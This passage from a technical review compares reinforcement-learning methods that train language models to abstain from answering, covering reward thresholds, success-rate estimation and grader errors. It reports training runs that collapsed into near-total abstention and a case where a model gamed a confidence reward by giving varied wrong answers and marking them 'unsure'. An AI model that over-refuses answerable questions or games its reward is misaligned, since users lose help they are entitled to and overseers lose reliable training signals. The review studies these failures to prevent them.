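The cancellation also removes the effect of query-specific rewards. In a group with 15 abstentions, a lone correct answer scores 1 − *r* higher than each abstention, and a lone wrong answer scores *r* lower. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the correct answer's advantage is 3.87 and the wrong answer's is −3.87 for any *r* between 0 and 1. AWA-RL's base rewards of 0.37 and 0.02 therefore produce the same threshold of 0.5.

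For AWA-RL, this shift mostly favours abstention. With a courage factor of 0.2, the base rewards set a cutoff of about 0.245 when the prior and current success rates agree. Suppose the model's success rate on a question is 0.3, which is above that cutoff. Training reinforces answering if the model already answers often, but if it rarely answers, a lone answer has an average advantage of 3.87 × (0.3 − 0.7), or about −1.55, so training discourages answering further. This dependence on the model's starting behaviour may help explain why a fixed refusal reward of only 0.05 led to 99.9% abstention when Zhang and colleagues trained the released model without first teaching it to search.

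A negative refusal reward reverses the effect, because a lone answer then gets +3.87 whether it is right or wrong. AWA-RL's batch penalty can therefore make a heavily abstaining model answer more often, but it also rewards some wrong answers and works only while some rollouts still answer.

### Why some published runs did not collapse

TruthRL and TIAR both use rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and report fewer hallucinations without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues consider these results consistent with their own account, because the intended threshold with these rewards is already 0.5 and the shift to 0.5 changes nothing. Selection or access to documents may also have made the training questions easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points on average. They add that a rising average reward is not evidence against a collapse, since it also rises when a model is collapsing.

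The second reason is plausible, and the results of Gao and colleagues give it some support. Before training, Llama was right on about 41% of the NaturalQuestions items that it answered and Qwen on about 34%, both below 50%. Both models abstained much more after training, and Qwen, the weaker one, abstained the most. This doesn't prove that shared parameters caused the change, because GRPO's groups of wrong answers and abstentions also push models toward abstaining.

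Che and colleagues also used AA-Omniscience scores to estimate how many models are at risk. When the benchmark launched, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored zero or below. The researchers argue that if a model's refusals follow a sharp confidence threshold, a negative score means that training with these rewards would initially push the model towards abstention. This argument doesn't apply to the best current models, which score well above zero, but a positive score doesn't rule out the same drift.

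For AWA-RL, the comparable condition for a collapse is an average success rate below the average refusal reward. The three example questions have prior success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.5. Their base refusal rewards average 0.5 with a courage factor of 1 but only 0.17 with a factor of 0.2, so lowering the factor should make a collapse less likely. The batch penalty can cancel this effect by raising the rewards when the model abstains too little. At an abstention rate of 5%, the three rewards rise to an average of about 0.76.

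### The effect of AWA-RL's citation scores

In AWA-RL's full training signal, citation coverage outweighs the answer or abstention reward by 3 to 2, and redundant citations lower a rollout's score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the citation scores teach the agent to search, while the other reward only teaches it whether to answer or abstain. The two roles would be separate only if abstentions and answers had similar citation scores.

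The instructions for the judge model contain no special rule for abstentions. The judge counts how many pieces of evidence for the reference answer appear in the citations, and it scores an empty list 0 for both coverage and redundancy. An abstention without citations therefore gets the lowest possible coverage score, even when abstaining was the right decision.

Take the earlier group of 4 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, with *r* at 0.37. Suppose the correct answers cite all the evidence, the wrong ones cite half of it and the abstentions cite nothing. Leaving redundancy aside, the advantages are:

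| Rollout | From the answer or abstention reward | From citation coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.22 | +4.24 | +7.46 |
| Wrong | −1.68 | 0.00 | −1.68 |
| Abstaining | +0.13 | −4.24 | −4.11 |

Abstaining now has a lower advantage than a wrong answer. If every answer were equally redundant, the redundancy score could add back at most 1.73 for abstentions. Even with that addition and a refusal reward of 1, the total for abstaining would be about −0.51.

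An agent can avoid most of this loss by citing what it found before it gave up. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to find the miles of highway in the city where a Chinese emperor greeted a guest. It identified the city as Nanjing, but the figure was missing from its copy of the Wikipedia article. It considered guessing 210 miles (the reference answer was 140), but abstained and cited two passages.

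Those citations could earn partial coverage, but an agent that abstains for lack of evidence will often have less to cite than one that answers correctly. The citation scores therefore probably make the agent more likely to answer, so the thresholds calculated from *r* alone are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run without the citation scores, so the size of the shift is unknown.

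## Can the success rate be estimated during training or predicted before an attempt?

Measuring success rates in advance, as AWA-RL does, takes extra computation, and the measurements don't reflect how the model changes during training. GRPO already produces a group of attempts at every question, so several methods estimate the success rate from those attempts. Another method uses how much the model's answers agree. A predictor could also estimate the chance of success from the question alone, before the model attempts it.

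### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses a simple estimate. It assumes the model can answer a question if at least one rollout in a group of eight is correct. In that case, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no rollout is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

These rewards imply a threshold on the current success rate. Suppose that one rollout abstains while *m* others in its group answer, each with a probability *p* of being correct. The abstention earns +1 if all *m* answers are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*m*, and −1 otherwise. An answer earns +1 with a probability of *p* and −1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when:

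(1 − *p*)^*m* > *p*

| Other rollouts that answer (*m*) | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

(GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this only a little. With seven other rollouts answering, it moves the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.22.)

The threshold rises as more rollouts abstain, because with fewer answers it is less likely that at least one is correct. Suppose a question has a success rate of 0.3. If seven other rollouts answer, the chance that they are all wrong is only 8%, so the model should answer too. If only two others answer, that chance is 49%, and the model should abstain. KARL's rewards can therefore speed up a drift towards abstention once it has started.

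Gao and colleagues train in two stages to avoid the abstention trap, in which groups of only wrong answers and abstentions teach the model to abstain more often early in training. In the first stage, half of the training questions use the rewards above. The other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no correct answer produces no learning signal. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's rewards, which should turn the remaining errors into abstentions. The switch follows a fixed schedule.

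The split in the first stage strongly affects how often the model abstains. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's rewards for every question from the start, the Llama model got 36% of the NaturalQuestions items right and abstained on 50%. When they used only the 1 and 0 rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and the final model never abstained.

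The results on NaturalQuestions with the half-and-half split were as follows. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
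| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, +1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the fixed ternary reward on both models, but also more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, KARL scores higher for Llama but lower for Qwen, where the extra answers were more often wrong than right. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 would produce the Qwen result, because it allows answers with less than a 50% chance of being right, which lose points on average under this scoring. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that penalises frequent abstention more heavily, and KARL scores higher on it for both models (66.8 to 59.8 for Llama and 51.3 to 26.0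 for Qwen).

Their test of different group sizes partly fits the formula. With groups of four, where the implied threshold is higher, the Llama model abstained on 57% of the questions, compared with 41% for groups of eight. Groups of 16 should have reduced abstention further, but the model still abstained on 42%.

KARL also depends on having hard enough training questions. Gao and colleagues trained one model on questions that the original Llama got right about 90% of the time. On such questions, it is extremely rare for all eight answers in a group to be wrong, so the model had almost no chance to learn to abstain. On the test questions, it abstained 0.5% of the time and was wrong 51% of the time.

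Estimating the success rate during training needs no extra rollouts. KARL trains in one pass through 19,200 questions with eight rollouts each, for a total of 153,600. Measuring the success rate beforehand with eight rollouts per question would have doubled that total.

### The same rule in search agents

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same rule to search agents. An abstention earns 0.5 if no rollout in its group is correct, and 0 otherwise. The choice of 0.5 hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the abstention reward when the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

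When Liu and colleagues tried this reward on its own, the agent learned to abstain on hard questions before it had learned to solve them. They therefore added three controls:

- Early in training, the reward is off unless fewer than 5% of the responses are abstentions.
- Once the agent's score on a validation set has stopped improving, for example for five steps in a row, the reward comes on.
- Even then, the reward stays off for any group with at least half as many different answers as rollouts. Liu and colleagues take such variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

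A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with BAPO averaged 50.5% accuracy and 57.8% precision across four sets of questions that require several facts. An agent trained only to answer correctly never abstained, so its accuracy and precision were both 51.7%. Compared with that agent, BAPO lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and raised precision by about six.

Tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter agent show how much the timing contributes:

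| Refusal reward | Accuracy | Precision | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 only if every rollout fails | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| The same, with all the controls | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

About half of the fall in abstention comes from restricting the reward to failed groups, and the other half from the controls. Most of the controls' effect comes from switching the reward off early in training, since removing only the rule about varied answers raised abstention to just 20.4%.

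Liu and colleagues also checked whether the refusals were justified. The agent trained only for correctness failed on about 77% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter agent declined, judging by five attempts. The agent that declined could probably have learned to answer many of the other 23%.

BAPO needs no measurement in advance, but it adds some computation later. Once the reward is fully active, if no rollout in a group is correct, BAPO generates up to two more groups, stopping when the agent answers correctly or abstains. A hard question can therefore take 24 rollouts instead of eight.

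### Using the share of correct answers

One lucky answer reverses the reward for abstaining under KARL and BAPO. TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, changes this reward more gradually because it uses *p̂*, the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. It starts with a refusal reward of 1 − 2*p̂*, which is +1 if every answer was wrong, 0 if half were correct and −1 if all were correct.

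Using this reward directly in GRPO causes what they call the coupling problem. All rollouts in a group share the same mean and standard deviation, so changing the reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of the answers. Suppose a group of eight has 1 correct answer, 4 wrong ones and 3 abstentions, so *p̂* is 0.2 and the refusal reward is 0.6. Compared with a refusal reward of 0, a reward of 0.6 raises the group mean from −0.375 to −0.15 and lowers the correct answer's advantage from 1.98 to 1.34. The model therefore learns less from the rare correct answers to hard questions.

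Pan and colleagues tested this version on AbstentionBench. Its average accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention F1 was almost the same, at 72.6 and 72.5 respectively.

TIAR avoids the problem by making the change after GRPO has calculated the advantages:

1. Give every rollout its fixed reward of +1, 0 or −1 and calculate the advantages as usual.
2. Calculate *p̂* from the rollouts that answered.
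3. Add λ × (1 − 2*p̂*) to the advantage of each abstention, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The default is 1.

In the example, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.54 to 1.14 and leaves the other advantages as they were.

The adjustment does nothing to prevent the abstention trap and may make it worse. In a group with 6 wrong answers and 2 abstentions, TIAR raises the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to +2.73. KARL's first stage removes the learning signal from half of such groups.

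Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions. The Llama model scored higher than fixed-reward training on abstention F1 in 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and on accuracy in 11 of 24, which is close to what chance would produce if the two methods were equally good.

They also claim the best abstention F1 in five of the benchmark's six categories. Each category is represented by one dataset, and the claim is true only if ties count and a win on either model is enough. Some of the differences are tiny. On the Known Unknowns dataset, TIAR raised the Llama model's F1 from 95.8 to 97.9, which corresponds to one fewer unwarranted abstention, while the Qwen model's F1 fell from 85.2 to 79.3.

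The effect of λ is erratic. This is the Llama model's accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time:

| Strength λ | Accuracy on FreshQA |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed rewards) | 54% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1.0 | 55% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilises training, but it's hard to see why 0.3 should be much worse than both 0 and 0.5. They trained each version only once, with one random seed, so random variation between runs is a plausible explanation. If that variation can lower a score by 17 points, it could easily hide or create the small gains they report for TIAR. Their averages don't resolve this either, because the fixed rewards have an average F1 of 72.45 in the coupling test, while TIAR's 71.9 is supposedly the highest average in the test of λ.

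The saving in computation is much clearer. Pan and colleagues also trained a model with R-Tuning, which labels questions in advance. To label them, they sampled 256 responses for each of 656 questions, or about 168,000 in total. TIAR's whole training run used about 10,000 rollouts and took 6.7 hours on 16 GPUs.

### Giving abstention a separate scale

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, separate answers from abstentions more completely. They discard any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer, which removes the groups responsible for the abstention trap. In the remaining groups they calculate the advantages of the answers from the answers alone. An abstention then gets the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by a gain, which depends on the shares of the group that were correct, wrong and abstaining:

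gain = wrong / (wrong + abstaining) × (1 − abstaining) − correct / (correct + wrong) × abstaining

The first term encourages abstention when the model often errs and rarely abstains. The second discourages abstention when the model often abstains on a question it tends to get right.

For the group with 1 correct answer, 4 wrong ones and 3 abstentions, the gain is about 0.28 and the correct answer's advantage is 2.00, so abstaining gets +0.56. The same group gives quite different results under each method:

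| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| 1 − 2*p̂* as the refusal reward | +1.34 | −0.99 | +0.87 |
| TIAR | +1.98 | −0.90 | +1.14 |
| UCPO | +2.00 | −0.50 | +0.56 |
| KARL or BAPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

(The last row assumes that BAPO's wrong answers earn 0. Its scoring gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.)

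TIAR encourages abstention most strongly here, because four of the five answers were wrong. KARL and BAPO discourage it, because one was right.

UCPO's gain also behaves differently from a threshold. It is close to 1 whenever abstentions are rare and some answers are wrong, even if the model gets the question right 90% of the time. It falls as abstention becomes more common and eventually turns negative. Training therefore pushes the model towards a particular abstention rate on each question. In a large group, the gain reaches zero at an abstention rate of about 22% for a success rate of 0.9, 44% for 0.5 and 72% for 0.1. A model with no other evidence would do better under an ordinary reward by always answering the first question and always abstaining on the last. (With small groups, Zeng and colleagues also smooth the gain over each batch, so these rates are only a guide to their experiments.)

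UCPO was compared with fixed refusal rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On mathematics, where the Llama model was right only 19% of the time before training, rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 led it to abstain on every question during training. The same rewards produced almost no abstention in Qwen3-8B, which started at 75%. UCPO avoided both extremes. It raised the Llama model's precision on mathematics to 28%, compared with 25% for the best fixed reward. On an F1 score that also penalises excessive abstention, UCPO reached 23, while the fixed rewards reached at most 13.

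The results on general multiple-choice questions are less favourable. UCPO had the highest precision for Llama, 59%, but its F1 of 43 was below the 51 achieved with a fixed reward of 0.2. The Llama model also abstained more often on these questions (47%) than on the mathematics problems (39%), although it was originally right more than twice as often on the general questions. A method that followed difficulty closely should have produced more abstentions on the mathematics problems.

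*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test comparing UCPO with a simpler approach, which trains a model only to answer accurately and then uses a separate classifier to withhold the least reliable answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, UCPO's answers were wrong 9.4 percentage points more often on average, across three models and three sets of factual questions. The gap for TruthRL, which uses fixed rewards, was 1.5 points.

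Group-based estimates also need the model to keep answering. If every rollout in a group abstains, the model learns nothing from that group under any of these four methods. Che and colleagues argue that their theory of collapse explains both the abstention trap and the bias that Zeng and colleagues tried to correct. If they are right, a better estimate of the success rate can make a collapse less likely, but it can't reverse a complete one.

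### Agreement among answers

KARL, BAPO, TIAR and UCPO all need a reference answer for each training question. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use agreement among the model's answers as a sign of confidence. Their method is called FISCORE, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention.
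2. A smaller language model puts answers with the same meaning into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. A rollout earns a confidence reward of 1 if it was "sure" and its cluster has at least five members, or if it was "unsure" and its cluster has fewer than five. Otherwise it earns 0.

This gives each answer to a question its own confidence estimate. It also treats varied answers as a reason to abstain, whereas BAPO treats them as a reason to stop rewarding abstention. Varied answers could indicate guessing or useful exploration, and the small effect of BAPO's rule suggests that how a method interprets them matters less than the timing of the abstention reward.

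Agreement between rollouts is a poor estimate of the success rate when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose that eight of ten rollouts give the same wrong day for the Tay Bridge opening and two give the right day. The estimated confidence is 0.8, but the success rate is 0.2. The confidence reward then trains the model to be sure of the wrong day and unsure of the right one.

A model can also exploit the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and calling it "sure". An and Xu therefore add a reward for matching the reference answer, so their method needs reference answers. When they set the weight of this added reward to zero, the model instead exploited the remaining reward by giving varied wrong answers, marking them "unsure" and abstaining on almost everything.

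The extra reward encourages correct answers but doesn't fix the confidence reward. In the Tay Bridge example, a rollout with the right day still gets a higher reward if it says "unsure". The confidence reward improves only once the right answer is common enough to form a large cluster.

An and Xu trained models on Pararel, a set of short factual completions, and tested them on Pararel and other question sets. Their main score combines how well a model answers the questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on the rest. On NaturalQuestions, the Llama model scored 61.3 with FISCORE and 49.5 with a similar method that used one agreement score for the whole group. But with FISCORE it answered only 21.7% of the questions correctly, down from 37.1% before training. On Pararel, R-Tuning, which relies on reference answers, scored 79.0, compared with 74.3 for FISCORE.

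FISCORE uses no fewer rollouts than KARL or TIAR, and its clustering adds some work. It could reduce the need to write reference answers, which could matter for questions that nobody has answered yet. An and Xu's experiments still needed reference answers, because the version without them failed.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Predicting the success rate before any attempt could avoid most of the sampling. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The models predicted this well on familiar kinds of questions and partly generalized to new tasks, though their calibration was worse there.

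Later researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. An and Xu point out that probes often need no additional generated text. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) is one example.

With such a predictor, a method like AWA-RL could avoid measuring the success rate of most questions in advance. The developer would still have to measure some questions, because the predictor has to learn from examples of success and failure. If a developer measured 1,000 of AWA-RL's 5,000 training questions with 16 attempts each and predicted the rest, the measurement would take 16,000 attempts instead of 80,000. This reduction would be especially useful for search agents, since each attempt can involve several searches.

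The predictor would probably need updating as the model changes. In the test of UCPO described above, Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals. When they retrained their probe on the new model, it largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That probe reads activations after the model has answered, so it has more information than a predictor that sees only the question.

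Predicting the success rate from the question alone is most limiting for search agents, because their chance of being right depends on what they find. The prediction could be useful for setting a refusal reward, but it wouldn't be enough for the agent to decide whether to answer after a particular search.

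## How reliable is an estimated success rate?

Errors in an estimated success rate carry over to any refusal reward that depends on it. Random errors shrink as the model makes more attempts. Most systematic errors make the model look less capable than it is, which raises the refusal reward and leads the model to abstain too often.

### Too few attempts

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and makes *N* independent attempts, the share of correct attempts has a standard error (its typical distance from *p*) of:

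√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*)

If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.18 with 8 independent attempts and 0.125 with 16. With 8 attempts, the estimate has a 29% chance of being at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

The usual problem on hard questions is that no attempt succeeds. If a model's true success rate is 5%, the chance of getting no correct answer is 66% with 8 attempts and 44% with 16. AWA-RL's floor would turn that result into an estimate of 0.05. This is right for a question with a 5% success rate but too high for one the model can never answer, and 16 failures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

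The courage factor γ changes how much an error in *p* matters, because AWA-RL's base refusal reward is 1 − *p*^γ.

| Correct answers in 16 attempts | Base reward, γ = 1 | Base reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

With the courage factor γ at 1, each additional correct answer lowers the reward by 0.06. With γ at 0.2, the second correct answer lowers it by 0.09 and the ninth by only 0.02. An error in the estimated success rate therefore changes the reward more at 0.2 than at 1 when the rate is below about 0.13, and less when it is above that.

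An error in the estimated success rate changes the best decision only if it moves the reward for abstaining past the expected reward for answering. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3 and γ is 0.2. The correct base reward for abstaining is 0.21, so the model should answer. If the model gets only 2 of 16 attempts right, the reward becomes 0.34, and abstaining becomes the better choice. The probability of getting 2 or fewer right is about 10%. With 8 attempts, the probability of an estimate low enough to reverse the decision is about 26%.

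A developer can reduce the random error by combining the attempts with a prior distribution, which is an assumption about success rates made before seeing any results. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which works like a number of imaginary attempts. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* correct and *b* wrong ones:

estimate = (*a* + correct attempts) / (*a* + *b* + all attempts)

With Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, 0 correct out of 16 gives an estimate of 1/18, or about 0.06. The prior pulls every estimate towards 0.5. This reduces the typical error from 0.125 to 0.111 for a true rate of 0.5, but raises it from 0.054 to 0.070 for a true rate of 0.05, because the estimates now average 0.10. At γ = 0.2, an estimate of 0.10 gives a base reward of 0.37 instead of the 0.45 that the true rate would give, so the prior makes the model somewhat too likely to answer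 its hardest questions. A prior centred on the model's average success rate would distort the estimates less if most of the questions were hard.

*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applied a similar correction to the average that the training algorithm subtracts from each reward. In tests on school mathematics, pulling each question's average towards the batch average gave the best final accuracy with 2, 4 and 8 rollouts per question. The ordinary per-question averages came closest to matching this with 8 rollouts, when they were least noisy.

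Two questions can have the same estimated success rate even when the developer knows much less about one of them. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the average is 0.5 both for a question with no attempts and for one with 8 correct answers out of 16. But the true rate for the first could easily be close to 0 or 1, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out about such uncertain estimates. A refusal reward calculated from the average would be the same for both questions.

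### A model that improves during training

Estimating the success rate from more attempts before training can't correct for later changes in that rate. Suppose a question has a prior success rate of 0.2, and the model then gets better at searching until its current success rate is 0.6. With γ at 1, the base refusal reward is still 0.8, while answering earns 0.6 on average, so abstaining earns more on a question that the model now usually gets right. A refusal reward based on the current rate would be 0.4, and answering would be the better choice.

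The outdated estimate also reverses the training signal for abstaining. In a group of 16 rollouts with 6 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 6 abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +0.31 if the refusal reward is 0.8, but −0.31 if it is 0.4.

Lowering the courage factor leaves more room for improvement. At γ = 0.2, the base reward for this question is only 0.28, well below 0.6. But AWA-RL's batch penalty also uses the old success rates, to calculate the expected abstention rate. Suppose the success rate on every question in a batch has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected abstention rate is still 28%, so if the model now abstains in only 5% of its rollouts, the penalty raises the refusal reward to about 0.87, which again favours abstaining.

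Estimates of this kind can go out of date quickly. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with GRPO and compared several estimates of question difficulty with fresh rollouts from the current model. Two independent sets of fresh rollouts differed by about 0.17 on average because of sampling error alone. Every existing method they tested was off by more than 0.25, including one that reused the results of the most recent earlier rollouts. The errors began to grow after about 40 training steps, and AWA-RL's published training curves cover 90.

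Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how much weight to give old results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in four passes through the data. For a tenth of the questions, they sampled 128 extra responses at each pass to closely approximate the current success rate. They compared this rate with estimates that combined new rollouts with older ones. The best estimate cut the weight of all earlier results to 40% at each new pass. Giving old and new results equal weight was worse than ignoring the old ones.

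How much to discount old results depends on how fast the model changes. Kim and colleagues got the best final accuracy with a weight of 0.5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose training reward levelled off early. *CERO* (2026) also discounts old results.

In one of AWA-RL's two settings, the average success rate may have changed only slightly during training. The model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on successful searches answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly, and reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of zero raised this to 55.2%. Success rates on individual questions could still have changed much more, in either direction. The released model's success rate probably also changed more, because that model had to learn to search during reinforcement learning.

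### Questions missing from the training set

AWA-RL's filter, which drops questions that the model always or never got right, depends on the same small samples. If the test uses 16 attempts, these are the chances that a question stays in the training set:

| True success rate | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 56% |

The filter could therefore remove many questions on which the model should clearly abstain. In an earlier project, *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave five search agents 16 attempts each at each of about 50,000 questions. On 13% of the questions, none of the 80 attempts matched the reference answer. AWA-RL drew its training questions from two of the same three question sets, and a single 7-billion-parameter model would probably fail every attempt on a larger share.

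Filtering can also bias the estimates for the questions that remain. If the developer estimates *p* from the same 16 attempts used for filtering, a question with a true rate of 1% that passes the filter gets an estimate of at least 6%. Questions with a true rate of 5% that pass get an average estimate of about 9%. This makes hard questions look easier and lowers their refusal rewards. An outdated estimate has the opposite effect when the model is improving. Estimating *p* from a separate set of attempts after filtering would avoid this bias.

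The questions missing from training matter less if the model learns a general rule of abstaining when its confidence is low, since it could then abstain on questions harder than any it trained on. This can fail, as Gao and colleagues found when a model trained only on easy questions almost never abstained. AWA-RL's filter is less drastic than that, because it keeps many questions with success rates between 5% and 25%.

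Putting hopeless questions back into training could cause problems. In a comparison without AWA-RL's rewards, Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. After this training, the released model abstained on 52% of the test questions and the fine-tuned model on only 2%. The effect evidently depends a lot on the starting model, and AWA-RL's rewards could also change it.

### Wrong verdicts from the grader

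A success rate counts the answers that a grader accepted, which may not be the answers that were right. Suppose the grader rejects a share *s* of correct answers and accepts a share *l* of wrong ones:

measured rate = *p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *l*

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error by comparing graders with people who looked up the facts. A language model that judged answers only against the reference list rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Exact matching, which requires the same wording as a reference answer, rejected 42% of the correct short answers from two models and accepted none of the wrong ones. It rejected 82% of the correct answers from five other systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

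If the same grader also assigns rewards during training, its errors reduce the average reward for answering as well as raising the refusal reward. The model then needs a higher true success rate before answering pays. For AWA-RL's base rewards, with the prior and current rates equal, the cutoffs become:

| Grader | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Language model with reference answers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
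| Exact matching, 42% of correct answers rejected | 0.86 | 0.42 |

These figures assume that errors are spread evenly over the questions, but many errors come from gaps in the reference list. Those errors affect the same question every time, so more attempts don't help. *A²Search* found that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, one of AWA-RL's sources, have more than one valid answer. If a model gives a valid answer to such a question 90% of the time, but half of those answers are missing from the list, the measured rate is 0.45, and with γ at 1 the model should abstain. AWA-RL's judge accepts any answer on a list of references, so the size of this problem depends on how complete the list is.

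Judges were also too strict more often than too lenient in other comparisons. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted about 3% of those they considered wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They found no mistakes among the 64 answers that exact matching had accepted. They had not drawn the 62 rejected answers at random, so 40 out of 62 is not an overall error rate.

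In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on at least 98% of the factual answers they both labelled. But the annotator followed the same grading guidelines as the judge, so this agreement doesn't rule out errors in the reference answers. Pan and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 82.3% against human labels for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge used for TIAR. They warn that its mistakes add noise to the advantages during training.

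Strict grading can cause a lot of unnecessary abstention even outside reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose formulas for adjusting a model's stated confidence. With a cutoff of 0.8, the adjusted confidence led to accepting 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence, and rejecting only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the study on new questions, the adjusted probabilities were again less accurate than the unadjusted ones, but the difference was about a sixth as large and could have been due to chance.

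Lenient errors are rarer but matter on the hardest questions. If a judge accepts 3% of wrong answers at random, a question the model always gets wrong has about a 39% chance of getting at least one "correct" verdict in 16 attempts. The question would then pass AWA-RL's filter with an estimated success rate of at least 0.06.

### From training questions to new ones

A user's question comes with no prior success rate or refusal reward, so the model has to predict from the question and any evidence it finds whether abstaining would have received a higher reward than answering in training. Even perfect estimates of the success rates on training questions can't guarantee that this prediction will be accurate.

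Terven and colleagues tested how well abstention carries over to new questions. They trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on NaturalQuestions. The rewards and prompts set a confidence threshold of 0.65 or 0.85 in the main tests. They also trained a separate selector that estimated whether each answer from the original model was correct and withheld the doubtful ones.

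| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NaturalQuestions: answered | NaturalQuestions: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Both methods answered fewer of the NaturalQuestions items, so they detected some of the difference in difficulty. But they still answered too many, since more than 35% of each method's answers were wrong and even the lower threshold allows no more than that. Exact matching probably inflated all of these error rates, because the reviewers found correct answers in both sets that it had marked wrong.

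The selector's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones fell less sharply. Given one of each, it ranked the right answer higher 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% on NaturalQuestions. It therefore kept much of its ability to distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones, even though its estimates of their reliability did not carry over.

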